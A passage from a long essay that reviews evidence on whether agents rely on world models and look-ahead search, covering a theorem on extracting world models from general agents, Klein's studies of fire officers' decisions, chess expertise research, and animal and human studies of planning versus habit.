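The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so it can only pick the better bet. If P is 0.5, a good robot presses blue when k is 5, because the door will almost certainly open more than five times, and red when k is 20. As the experimenter raises k from 0 to 25, a perfect robot switches from blue to red at 12 or 13. Dividing that number by 25 gives an estimate for P of 0.48 or 0.52. The experimenter gets this estimate by watching only the robot's first move, without touching the door. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome produces a complete set of estimated probabilities, which Richens and colleagues call a world model.

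An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late, but not by much without breaking the limit on its failures. If P̂ is the estimate, the error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Each try at the handle counts as two steps of the goal and the button as one, so 25 tries make n = 51. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0, the bound is √(0.5/50) = 0.1, which guarantees an estimate between 0.4 and 0.6. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate has δ = 0.9, which raises the bound to about 0.32. But if it maintains that fraction on goals of depth 501, the bound falls back to 0.1. So even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate model if its goals are long enough.

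Rare events can be missing from the model. If the true probability P is 0.01 and n is 51, even a perfect agent's estimate can be off by 0.02, twice the true value. The door probably won't open in 25 tries, so the agent can bet correctly while treating it as permanently stuck.

By contrast, Richens and colleagues proved that agents whose goals must come true immediately after their first action don't need a world model, even to behave perfectly. Suppose such an agent has to open a door with one of two keys and always picks the first. This choice is perfect if both keys always work, and also if neither ever does, so nobody can tell from it how likely either key is to work.

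An older result, the "good regulator theorem" of 1970, supposedly proved that anything capable of controlling a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that, under its definitions, a policy that takes the same action in every state could count as a model. Their own stricter definition requires a model to predict what each action will do, but their theorem applies only to agents that can pursue many different goals. Brooks's robot Herbert only collected drink cans, so their theorem doesn't imply that it contained a world model.

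Richens and colleagues tested the extraction method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. The method worked even though the agents failed completely at some of the goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. However, they had built these agents to learn a world model and plan with it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the method can recover an existing world model, but no evidence about whether an agent built without one would acquire it.

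### Agents that can't see where they are

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments the agent can't fully observe. For random agents, the theorem requires a failure rate δ below one half, because a robot that chooses between red and blue by coin toss will always do at least half as well as the best robot, even though its choices reveal nothing about the door.

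He also found that simpler bets work. The experimenter can ask the robot to choose between opening the door on a single try and failing to open it several times in a row. If a perfect robot prefers three failures in a row to one success, then (1 − P)³ is at least P, so P is at most about 0.318. If it prefers one success to four failures in a row, P is at least about 0.276. Together, these two choices narrow P to a range of about four percentage points.

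The result for partly hidden environments is stranger, as Cifuentes remarks, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. He explains that the goals have no deadline, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the handle as often as it needs to. The agent needs knowledge only for its first choice, when it decides which bet is more likely to succeed. He suggests that the result might fail if agents also had to be quick. It does fail in some environments if the goals refer to what the agent observes instead of the true state. If every state looks the same, an agent can do perfectly on such goals without knowing anything about the world behind its observations.

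Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, assume that the environment can return to its starting point between attempts, so the same situation can be tested repeatedly. They recover a model of what the agent will observe, and imperfect resets add only a small error.

### Containing a model without using it

Richens and colleagues write that they have proved that a model exists in the policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)", and that they aren't trying to recover whatever model the agent itself uses to choose its actions. They don't claim that a general agent must plan. The conference proceedings list their paper as *General agents need world models*, but "contain" describes the result better, since "need" can suggest that the agent consults the model.

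An experimenter could extract a world model from an agent that only memorises answers. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible combinations of state, action and outcome. With 25 values of k for each, the experimenter asks at most 50,000 questions. An agent could store the right button for each question, along with fixed directions for getting back to the state it has to try next. It would do perfectly on every goal that the proof uses, yet it would never predict anything when choosing an action. The information about the doors would be spread across its stored list of red and blue buttons.

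Defenders of search can reply that this agent would have no answer for a goal that wasn't on the list. The theorem is supposed to be about general agents, and Cifuentes points out that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth. No agent could store an answer to each. A model of the environment is much smaller. In the environment that Richens and colleagues tested, each action had at most five possible outcomes, so a full model would contain no more than 500 non-zero probabilities. It seems natural for a compact agent to store those and work out its actions from them.

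But having many goals doesn't always require planning. Suppose each goal is to visit five of the 20 states in a given order. Allowing repeats, there are 3.2 million such goals, and a table listing a first move for each goal from each starting state would have 64 million entries. An agent could instead store one good step from each state towards each possible next target. That takes 400 entries, possibly fewer than the number of probabilities in the model, and the agent only has to keep track of which target comes next. It could complete any such list, even one it had never seen, without looking beyond the next target.

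The strategy stops working when the agent has to weigh one uncertain route against another. Richens and colleagues give the example of a robot that can either repair a machine itself or find an engineer. The better choice depends on how likely each step is to fail. If the robot has never faced that pair of options, an obvious way to choose is to predict each one's chance of success and compare them, which would be search over consequences. But a learned estimate of how well each option usually turns out might also be enough. Richens and colleagues accept that people sometimes handle new tasks with quick heuristics, and claim only that any agent's ability to generalise depends on how well it can learn how the world works.

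A proof that the agent must compare the options when it chooses would have to limit the agent's size, because an unlimited agent could store the answer to every comparison in advance. The theorem about world models has no such limit and applies even to agents as large as Block's table of conversations. Jonsson and Backstrom's theorem does limit size and speed, but it does not rule out a compact policy that wins on 99 out of 100 panels.

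## How experts decide under time pressure

People can't store an answer to every choice in advance, and in an emergency they may have only seconds to act. In 1985 the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues set out to learn how fire officers decide what to do at a fire. They expected that officers would be too rushed to weigh many options and would compare only two. According to ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, the first fire chief Klein met said the interview would be short because he didn't make decisions.

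*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes interviews with 26 officers about 32 incidents. The officers had an average of 23 years' experience, and the researchers asked them for unusual or demanding incidents. Each officer first told the whole story. The interviewers then went back through it along a timeline, asking what the officer had seen, known and wanted at each moment.

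The researchers divided each story into *decision points*, moments when the officer could have done something else. Officers rarely saw alternatives, so the interviewers sometimes had to ask what a foolish novice might have done, or suggest an option. The researchers found 156 decision points and sorted them by how the officer chose. The table separates a fire at an oil pumping station from the other incidents.

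| How the officer chose | Other incidents | Pumping station |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar kind of situation and knew what to do | 117 (87%) | 10 (45%) |
| Compared options | 10 (7%) | 8 (36%) |
| Had to invent an option | 7 (5%) | 4 (18%) |

Officers compared options at 18 decision points, less than 12% of the total, although the number is given as 16 in the report's discussion section. They made 78% of their decisions in under a minute. When they compared options, they usually chose based on a single consideration. One officer, who had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned, used a ladder instead of the remains of the staircase because the ladder was safer.

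The pumping station fire is the study's closest example of a hard, unfamiliar problem. An oil tank ruptured in midwinter and caught fire, and the crews from six small towns had never seen anything like it. They compared options about five times as often as officers did elsewhere in the study. But they also had hours to decide instead of seconds, and they usually decided in groups, so novelty may not be the whole explanation. Comparing options didn't help them much. They didn't know what to expect from any of the options, took few actions in the first two days, and spent the third day only planning. The fire took a week to contain. Klein and colleagues give most of the credit to consultants who had fought fires of that size before and saw immediately what to do.

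### The recognition-primed decision model

Klein and his colleagues called their explanation the *recognition-primed decision model*, which Klein describes in a chapter of *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993). An officer who recognises a type of situation also knows which goals are realistic, which cues to watch, what should happen next and how people usually respond. The officer's next step depends on how well this knowledge fits the situation.

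In the simplest version, the officer does the usual thing. A captain checking a reported basement fire in a four-storey apartment building found flames climbing the laundry chute. Firefighters attack a fire in a vertical shaft from above, so he sent hoses to the floors above without considering other options. This is a cached response, much as the Dreyfus account of expertise would predict. His order came too late, because the fire had already passed the second floor. When he saw signs of fire at the front of the building, he recognised a different kind of fire, called for more crews and started an evacuation.

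In a second version, the situation is unclear or stops behaving as expected, so the officer looks for more information or tries another interpretation. In one house fire, an officer sprayed water at the apparent source of the flames, with little effect. The room was getting very hot and strangely quiet. He had no idea what was going on, but he ordered his crew out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. He put his decision down to a sixth sense, but the researchers inferred that he had noticed a mismatch with the pattern he knew, which he could do without predicting the collapse.

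People can also diagnose a situation by imagining how it might have come about. Klein gives the example of an Israeli general who had to decide what to do about an off-course Libyan airliner in 1973. The plane had seemed about to land and then turned away to the west. The general tried to imagine why an honest pilot would do that, couldn't, and concluded from this that the flight wasn't legitimate. It was a lost passenger flight, and more than a hundred people died when Israeli fighters brought it down. The general was searching through explanations of past events rather than the consequences of his own actions.

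In the third version, the officer has a likely action in mind but isn't sure it suits the case. The officer imagines carrying it out, which Klein calls *mental simulation*, then goes ahead if it seems to work, adjusts it if it nearly works, and otherwise moves on to the next most typical action. The officer takes the first acceptable action, even if a better one exists.

### A rescue from an overpass

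In one of the 32 incidents, this process failed several times in a row. A woman had gone over the side of a highway overpass and landed on the metal supports of a road sign. She lay across them face down and semi-conscious while two firefighters held her arms and legs. The lieutenant in charge had to find a way to secure her.

1. He first thought of the standard rescue harness, which fastens from the front. He imagined his crew turning her over and saw that this would endanger her and them. He then imagined fastening it from behind, but thought it would strain her back.
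2. He considered a rescue strap, the usual second choice. It also fastens from the front, so he rejected it for the same reasons.
3. He tried to think of another way to use the strap, but found none simple enough to explain to his crew.
4. He remembered the belt that firefighters wear to clip themselves to ladders. It has one buckle and fastens easily from behind. He could see nothing wrong with it, so he sent for one.

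He did all this in less than a minute and never compared two pieces of equipment. But he accepted or rejected each one by predicting what it would lead to, which is search over consequences, one candidate at a time. So the finding that experts seldom compare options does not show that they seldom search. Much of his decision still depended on learned responses, since the first two candidates were standard equipment and came to mind in the standard order.

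The belt didn't work either, because ladder belts are made to fit firefighters in thick coats and the woman was slender. She slid through it and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew who had raised a ladder from the road below. The lieutenant realised only afterwards that a rope tied round her wrists would have held her. A more careful simulation might have revealed that the belt was too big, but it wouldn't have made him think of the rope. Supporters of the mixed view describe this as the weakness of a shortlist.

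Another officer's simulation went better. He found an unconscious driver trapped in a car whose roof was almost severed. The standard procedure was to prise the car open with a hydraulic tool, but he wondered whether his crew could lift the driver out through the top, which he had heard of but never tried. He imagined the lift at least twice, including the angle and the support for the driver's back, before ordering it. The driver's legs turned out to be wedged under the dashboard, but other firefighters freed them and the plan succeeded.

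### How much a person can simulate

Klein and his colleague Beth Crandall also studied how complicated these simulations get. They have at most three moving parts and six steps, according to a passage by Klein that a reader posted on Bookmate, a reading app.

Within those limits, a person can follow one line of events but not many branching ones. Someone who considered two possibilities at each of six steps would have 64 sequences to imagine. The lieutenant on the overpass imagined a handful of possibilities, far fewer than AlphaGo Zero examined before each move. Experience probably makes up for some of this limitation by supplying good candidates and leaving out unimportant details. An officer who can treat a hose crew as one moving part has two left for the fire and the building, while a novice may use up all three on the crew.

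Short simulations can therefore catch an obvious fault in a plan, but they're a poor way to design a large project from scratch. People can extend them by writing things down, building models or consulting others, as the crews at the pumping station did.

### When intuition deserves trust

The model presents experts' first ideas in a flattering light. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how often intuitive judgements go wrong, and he and Klein worked together for several years to find out where they disagreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), they report that they agreed on most things. They conclude that intuition becomes skilled only under two conditions:

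- The environment must be regular enough that cues a person could notice reliably indicate what will happen, or what an action will achieve.
- The person must have a chance to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't say how, but detailed interviews uncovered a range of cues, including some that the medical literature hadn't yet described. People who pick individual stocks or forecast politics decades ahead fail the first condition, because they have almost no reliable cues to learn. Cues can be reliable without guaranteeing the outcome, so poker players can learn to recognise good bets even though they will lose some of them.

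Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his hunches come true.

The first condition applies to search as much as to intuition. If nobody can predict politics decades ahead, imagining the distant results of a policy won't help much. Search and intuition differ on the second condition, because search can still work on a new problem if its parts are familiar. The lieutenant presumably had little practice at rescuing people from road signs, but he knew where each harness fastened. The officers at the pumping station had no such knowledge.

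To use search in this way, an expert has to notice that the usual response no longer fits. Kahneman and Klein count this ability as a mark of real expertise, and mention doctors who realise that a case matches no familiar illness and start a deliberate search for the diagnosis. But they warn that confidence is a poor guide, since a mistaken intuition feels the same as a sound one. Skill can also vary between tasks within one profession, so an auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices and bad at spotting fraud. An expert may therefore apply a learned response to a new problem without realising that the problem is new.

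### Whether the officers' accounts are reliable

The fireground study depends on what officers remembered. Eleven of the 32 incidents had happened within the previous three months, but four were more than five years old. People also often can't explain their own thinking accurately, as the nurses' difficulty illustrates. In *Gary Klein's Sources of Power*, a review of Klein's later book, Collins accepts that stories can convey the finer points of expertise but doubts that they can reliably identify causes.

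Klein and his colleagues had some good replies. They had expected to find comparisons, and their interviewers looked for deliberate reasoning before asking about anything else. Officers firmly denied comparing options, even when the questions invited them to say they had. The researchers also chose demanding incidents, which should have involved more deliberation than ordinary fires. Klein argued that anyone who believes officers compared options unconsciously has to show that they did. This is a reasonable rule for a debate, but it doesn't settle whether they did. The interviews are fairly good evidence that officers rarely compared options consciously, but much weaker evidence about anything they weren't aware of.

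The percentages also depend on how the researchers counted. Outside the pumping station, officers compared options at 7% of decision points, which is still about one comparison for every three incidents. The percentage would have been much higher if the researchers had left out moments when the officer saw no alternative. They did not formally measure whether different coders would classify the same decision the same way, though colleagues read and criticised each analysis. They said they were suggesting hypotheses and did not regard the data as firm evidence for the model.

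None of their categories recorded mental simulation, which is the bigger gap for the question of search. In a decision in the "recognised" row, the officer might have responded automatically or might have tested the response mentally first. The figures therefore support the claim that experts seldom compare options, but the evidence that they test a single option when a case is unfamiliar comes from a few vivid stories like the overpass rescue.

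Kahneman and Klein write that later studies replicated the model in military command, system design and the management of offshore oil installations, and that researchers have also tested it in the laboratory, including on the first moves chess players think of. Some evidence for mental simulation doesn't rely on people's recollections. The psychologist Mary Hegarty (2004) dismisses reports such as Nikola Tesla's claim to have run machines in his head for weeks as anecdotes, but finds more objective evidence that people sometimes simulate when they reason about mechanical problems. Christensen and Schunn (2009), in *The Role and Impact of Mental Simulation in Design*, analysed records of engineers at work and found that they tended to begin simulations when they were more uncertain than usual. This fits Klein's account of when people simulate, but it doesn't show how well the engineers would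 have done without simulating.

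## Recognition and look-ahead in human chess

Chess provides firmer evidence than interviews with fire officers because players record every move, ratings measure their strength, and a computer program can measure how much each mistake worsened a player's position. Psychologists have used chess since the 1940s to study whether experts recognize the right move or calculate it.

The psychologist Adriaan de Groot published the founding study in 1946. He showed players positions from real games and asked them to think aloud while they chose a move. On one position, five grandmasters considered an average of about 35 moves, and five weaker experts about 31. Both groups also looked about equally far ahead, but the grandmasters turned to the good moves much sooner. In *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, the psychologist Fernand Gobet recalls de Groot's remark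 that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

A grandmaster who considers 35 moves is searching, so this study doesn't show that masters don't calculate, though people often cite it as evidence of that. De Groot spent most of his 460-page book on how players search. His result suggests only that grandmasters don't search much more than other experts, and even that is uncertain with so few players. According to *The Cognitive Psychology of Chess*, an article on chess.com, the psychologist Dennis Holding objected that the experiment couldn't have detected the differences that exist.

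### Patterns in memory

In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon explained how masters grasp a position quickly. They showed a master, a good club player and a beginner positions of about 25 pieces for five seconds each, then asked them to rebuild each one from memory. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master's advantage disappeared.

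Chase and Simon concluded that a master remembers familiar groups of pieces, which they called *chunks*, and estimated that masters know roughly 50,000 of them. A chunk can also bring a move to mind. Gobet and Simon explain in *Expert Chess Memory* (1998) that this lets masters find good moves with only moderate look-ahead. They also found that the masters they tested used much larger chunks than the single master in Chase and Simon's 1973 study.

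Remembering a position is a different task from choosing a move, so the experiment shows that masters have stored many patterns but not how much they rely on them during a game. To find that out, researchers have mostly studied how players perform when they have little time to search.

### Playing fast

Garry Kasparov sometimes played whole national teams of four to eight players at once. At the normal pace of about three minutes a move, he would have had between 20 and 45 seconds for each of his own moves. Gobet and Simon analysed these matches in 1996 and found that he played only about 100 rating points below his usual level. They took this as evidence that his strength came mostly from recognition. But a drop of 100 points would have taken him from first to about tenth in the world. His results also varied a lot, and even after Gobet added four more matches, the middle half of his results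 spanned about 200 points.

Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, studied tournaments of blitz chess, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game, less than 5% of the normal time. Blitz results still accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' ordinary ratings. Burns also predicted that taking away time for search would narrow the gaps between players, but less so among stronger players. The results supported both predictions, so the study contains evidence for both search and recognition.

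In 1995, Klein and several colleagues asked chess players to think aloud about difficult positions and found that the first move a player mentioned was usually far better than a random legal move. Klein's account of fire officers would predict this result. It shows that recognition provides good candidate moves, but not that players could safely play the first move they thought of without examining it further.

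### Evidence that calculation matters

Holding thought search was the most important part of chess skill. He argued that players, much like chess programs, rely on looking ahead, evaluating the resulting positions, and general knowledge. He drew on experiments designed to disrupt search while leaving recognition intact. According to Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, such disruption seems to harm experts' play more than novices'. The Dreyfus brothers found some evidence against Holding's view when Julio Kaplan played well while adding numbers, but he was only one player.

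In 2003 Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst compared three kinds of games between the same grandmasters: normal games, rapid games with less than 30 seconds a move, and blindfold games, where the players couldn't see the position and moved at about the rapid pace. They used a chess program to find blunders, which they defined as moves at least 1.5 pawns worse than the best one.

| Type of game | Blunders per 1,000 moves |
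|---|---|
| Normal | 5.02 |
| Rapid | 6.85 |
| Blindfold | 7.63 |

A grandmaster who makes 40 moves a game would therefore blunder about once in five normal games and once in three or four rapid ones. Chabris and Hearst considered this difference a substantial loss. Gobet replied that the players had less than a sixth of the time in rapid games but made only 36.5% more blunders. He argued that the increase should have been larger if search were the key to their skill.

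Gobet assumes that a player who examines a sixth as many positions plays much worse, but search depth falls more slowly than the number of positions. If a player considers three moves at each step, every extra step triples the number of lines, so cutting the lines to a sixth reduces depth by fewer than two steps. A modest rise in blunders is therefore compatible with a lot of search. Gobet is more convincing when he says that counting blunders misses the small errors that decide many games between top players. Expert ratings can also miss differences in skill. In a 1988 comparison of fast and normal chess, two grandmasters' ratings of the moves failed to separate masters from ordinary club players, even in the normal games.

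Grandmasters did not blunder reliably more often in the blindfold games than in the rapid ones. They can evidently keep track of a position in their heads, which look-ahead requires, though Chabris and Hearst acknowledged that the players may have been more cautious without a board.

In *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making*, Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012) gave players up to five minutes on each problem and compared the first move they mentioned with their final choice. Stronger players had better first ideas, but both stronger and weaker players improved on them by thinking longer. Lack of time seems to do the most harm in tactical positions, where the outcome depends on a short, exact sequence of moves. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022) found that less skilled players did worse in tactical positions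 than in strategic ones, especially under time pressure.

Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, found that the stronger player's advantage shrank as games got faster, both on an internet chess server and in world championship matches. They concluded that slow thinking matters at least as much to strong players as to weak ones, whereas Burns had found that strong players depend on it less. The advantage may also have shrunk because fast games involve more luck.

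### Why speed doesn't settle the matter

A blitz player who makes 40 moves in five minutes has an average of seven and a half seconds for each. Suppose recognition brings three moves to mind, and she imagines the likeliest reply to each and chooses the move with the best predicted outcome. This is search over consequences, and she may well have time to spare. A strong blitz move could therefore be a cached response or the result of a short search among good candidates, and the move alone doesn't show which.

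The correlation between blitz and normal results doesn't separate recognition from search either. If blitz made every player exactly 500 points weaker, the correlation would be perfect despite the large loss of skill. Players who calculate well in slow games probably also calculate quickly, so differences in search ability could also produce much of the correlation.

Extra time is just as ambiguous, because a player who improves after five minutes may have looked further ahead or may have noticed a pattern she missed at first. Gobet's computer model of a chess player, described in *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* (1997), predicts that both happen. The model stores chunks and larger patterns called *templates*, which have slots for details that vary. It uses these to propose moves, then generates the resulting position and matches patterns there too. With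 150,000 chunks, roughly as many as a grandmaster has, templates supply 62% of the moves it examines, chunks 23% and general rules of thumb 15%.

So even this leading recognition theory includes search. In *Pattern recognition makes search possible* (1998), Gobet and Simon accept two of Holding's criticisms, that Chase and Simon underestimated the size of chunks and how well experts store new information in long-term memory. They reject the rest, partly because they think he misunderstood the role of recognition in a complete theory of skill. The debate about chess is mostly over how much recognition and look-ahead each contribute, and few of these psychologists think masters can do without look-ahead.

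### Four in a row

Chess is so complicated that researchers struggle to infer from a player's moves how far ahead she looked. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a simpler game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 10^16 possible unfinished positions, too many for anyone to memorise.

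The researchers wrote a program to imitate human players. It chooses a move as follows.

1. It scores each possible move by counting useful arrangements on the resulting board, such as three pieces in a line that could still become four.
2. It discards moves that score badly.
3. It takes the line of play that looks best so far, adds the opponent's possible replies, and revises the score.
4. It repeats this, switching to another line whenever that one looks better, until it stops and plays the best move it has found.

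In one example, two moves score 2.3 and 1.8. The program examines the first and finds an opponent's reply that reduces its score to 0.3, so the second now looks better. To imitate human mistakes, the program also adds random errors to its scores and overlooks some arrangements.

Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted the program to each of 40 people and then tested it on moves they had not used for fitting. It predicted 41% of them exactly, far more than chance. They compared it with 22 alternatives and found that predicting people's choices well required a search. They also tracked the eyes of ten players, who tended to look at the squares the program visited in its search.

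In another experiment, 30 people played five sessions against computer opponents. Their estimated *planning depth*, the length of the best line in the fitted program's search, grew by about one step over the five sessions, although they were playing faster. Their ratings rose by about 90 points, of which Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking less. The weights the players gave to different arrangements did not improve.

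Among 1,000 users of a mobile game, planning depth similarly rose by a little under one step over their first 100 games. Unlike in the laboratory, the weights also improved, perhaps because these users started with worse ones.

Nobody observed this planning directly, and the estimates of four to six steps are higher than players' own reports. The estimates fall if the program stops searching once its choice is unlikely to change, but they still grow with practice. A player might also have learned to recognise an arrangement missing from the program, which could look like deeper search. Van Opheusden and colleagues found no sign of this and got the same pattern from several versions of the program, but they accept that they can't rule it out.

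The same study is relevant to the argument about blitz. Players with only five seconds a move still planned an estimated five steps or so ahead. With 20 seconds, they planned further but played no better, apparently because they also overlooked more. So players can search even when they move fast, and searching longer doesn't guarantee a better move.

More skilled players were also better at remembering the arrangements that the program uses to score a board. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that practice improves recognition, which lets players take in each position faster and so have time to examine more positions and search more deeply. Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, agree that the players searched more deeply as they improved, but describe the game as relatively simple. Chess has many patterns that are less obvious, and van Opheusden and colleagues expect learning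 them to account for more of a chess expert's skill.

### Millions of online games

In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) analysed how long players spent on each move in more than 12 million online games. For each position, they compared the move a chess program preferred after looking one step ahead with the one it preferred after looking 15 steps ahead. Players took longer when the deeper search led to a better move, and this effect was larger in stronger players. Experts therefore have some sense of when their first idea needs checking, as the mixed view requires.

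Kuperwajs and colleagues used the same method to choose two positions that had each occurred more than 12,000 times. In one, the deeper search doesn't change the best move. In the other, it finds a move that raises the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points. Each player had between one and 15 minutes per game. With more time, players chose better moves in the second position but not in the first. Weaker players improved the most, while stronger players already chose well in the fastest games.

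This is better evidence for look-ahead than an average over whole games, because extra time helped only where search should help. But it comes from just two positions, which recur thousands of times and so can't have been new to everyone. Some of the strong players may have remembered the answer.

Researchers can't simply compare quick moves with slow ones either. Silicon Canals describes an analysis in which players with more total time chose better moves, but the moves they spent longest on tended to be worse. Players spend longest on difficult positions, where they are more likely to go wrong however long they think. Thinking longer may also help players in later games. Schut, Russek and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in online chess increases with more time spent thinking and diversity of experience*, found that players who think for longer improve more, which would make sense if people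 store the results of their searches somewhat as AlphaZero's network does.

### Unfamiliar positions

Nearly every chess game soon reaches a position that has never occurred before, but most of these positions resemble ones a master knows. In 1982, Holding and Robert Reynolds tried to create less familiar positions by placing pieces almost at random. After a brief look, stronger players remembered these boards no better than weaker players did, but they chose better moves when they had time to think. Their advantage therefore can't have come only from recognising whole familiar positions. Later experiments found that masters remember random boards slightly better than weaker players do, so some small familiar patterns probably remained.

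Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Gobet ran a more natural test in 2009. Serious players specialise in particular openings, and each opening leads to its own kinds of position. The researchers gave experts problems from their own openings and from openings they didn't play. In their own openings, experts solved problems about as well as players 200 rating points stronger. They also considered fewer moves in familiar positions than in unfamiliar ones, and followed them further. This fits the mixed view closely. When experts can't trust their shortlist, they consider more moves and have less time to follow each one.

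*People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026) covers more than 100 board games that its participants had never played. A program that simulates play quickly and looks only a short way ahead predicted their choices better than one that searched about five steps deep, as van Opheusden's experienced players did. So people seem to search when a game is new, but not very far ahead.

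However, lack of experience doesn't always keep search shallow. The puzzles in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025) required between one and eight steps of planning to collect gems. At each level of difficulty, the program that planned exactly as far as the puzzle required best matched people's first attempts. Players had no opponent whose replies they had to guess, which may be why they could plan so much further.

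## Planning and habit in animal and human brains

A chess move doesn't show how the player chose it. Psychologists can test how an animal chooses by changing the value of an outcome after the animal has learned how to get it. An animal that chooses by predicting outcomes should adjust at once, while one that relies on stored values or habits should carry on as before until it learns otherwise from experience.

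The idea goes back to Edward Tolman. In 1930 he and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats through a maze with 14 choice points once a day. Some rats found food at the end every day, while others found nothing for ten days and kept entering dead ends. On the eleventh day these rats found food too, and on the twelfth they made about as few wrong turns as the rats fed from the start. They had evidently learned the layout without a reward. Tolman called this *latent learning* and took it as evidence that rats have something like a map.

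### Spoiling the food

The standard modern test is *outcome devaluation*.

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for sugar pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter gives the rat pellets and then injects it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. After several rounds of this, the rat eats far fewer pellets. For comparison, other rats get the pellets and the illness at separate times.
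3. The rat goes back to the lever, which now delivers nothing.

The lever must deliver no pellets, because a rat that received them could learn directly that pressing now has a bad result. Without pellets, the rat has a reason to press less only if it combines two facts it learned separately, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are now unpleasant.

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported in 1981 that rats press a lever less for food pellets once eating the pellets has been followed by illness (recounted in Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*). Adams then varied the amount of training. After 100 rewarded presses, making the rats ill after they ate the pellets still reduced pressing. After 500, these rats pressed about as often as rats whose pellets had never been followed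 by illness. Practice seems to have turned a choice based on the outcome into a habit.

In Balleine and Dickinson's experiments, rats had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar solution. After a single bout of illness, the rats cut back on the second action, but they cut back on the first only if they had tasted the sugar again in the meantime. Until they tasted it again, they may have correctly predicted that the first action led towards sugar but still valued sugar as they had before the illness. A searcher can therefore have an accurate world model and still choose badly because its valuation of the outcome is out of date. Balleine and colleagues attribute the change in the second action to a simpler process, in which cues close to the food directly raise or lower an animal's effort.

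Long training doesn't always produce habits either. Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, rewarded rats according to how many times they pressed a lever, and the rats' sensitivity to the outcome appeared to grow with practice. Iguchi and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, made a new reward available about once a minute and found sensitivity to the outcome after 8 days of training but not after 2 or 16. In people, *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to create habits in the laboratory, including one in which extended practice at avoiding shocks made people respond more for both valued and devalued outcomes.

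### Two systems competing for control

Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan offered an influential explanation of Adams's result in 2005. They proposed that the brain evaluates actions in two ways. One system, which they associated with the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain, works through a tree of actions and consequences. The other, which they associated with part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, stores a value for each action and corrects it after each reward. In its simplest form, the correction is

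new value = old value + α × (reward received − old value),

where α sets how fast the system learns. The term in brackets is the *prediction error*. Suppose pressing has a stored value of 8 and α is 0.1. Spoiling the pellets away from the lever leaves the 8 untouched. Once the rat starts pressing for nothing, the value falls to 7.2 after one press and 6.5 after two, and takes seven presses to drop below 4. The planner would have arrived at a low value before the first press.

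Daw, Niv and Dayan suggested that the planning and habit systems each track their own uncertainty, and that the more certain one takes control. Early in training this is usually the planner, because it can use each observation in many calculations, whereas the habit system's stored values improve slowly. Habits take over later, when the stored values have become reliable but the planner still makes mistakes because it has to approximate long calculations. This should happen sooner for actions far from the reward, which require the planner to look further ahead. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011) proposes a different rule. Planning takes time, so an animal should plan only when a better choice is worth the delay.

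Both rules imply that animals should plan most when a situation is fairly new and the stakes justify the effort, as the mixed view of search and learned responses also predicts. But an animal can't plan until it has learned what its actions do, which might be why Iguchi's rats ignored the outcome after only two days.

### The two-step task

In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task that provides evidence about planning on every trial, whereas a devaluation test gives one result per animal. A person first chooses between two options, A and B. A leads to state X 70% of the time and state Y the other 30%, while B does the reverse. In either state, the person chooses between two more options, each of which pays out with a probability that drifts slowly between 25% and 75%.

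Suppose someone picks A, lands in Y by a rare transition, and wins. A purely model-free learner credits A, since choosing A came before the win, and so becomes more likely to choose it again. A planner learns that Y is worth visiting, and B is the better way to get there. If she had thought both states paid 50% and now thinks Y pays 60%, her estimates are

- for A: 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 60% = 53%
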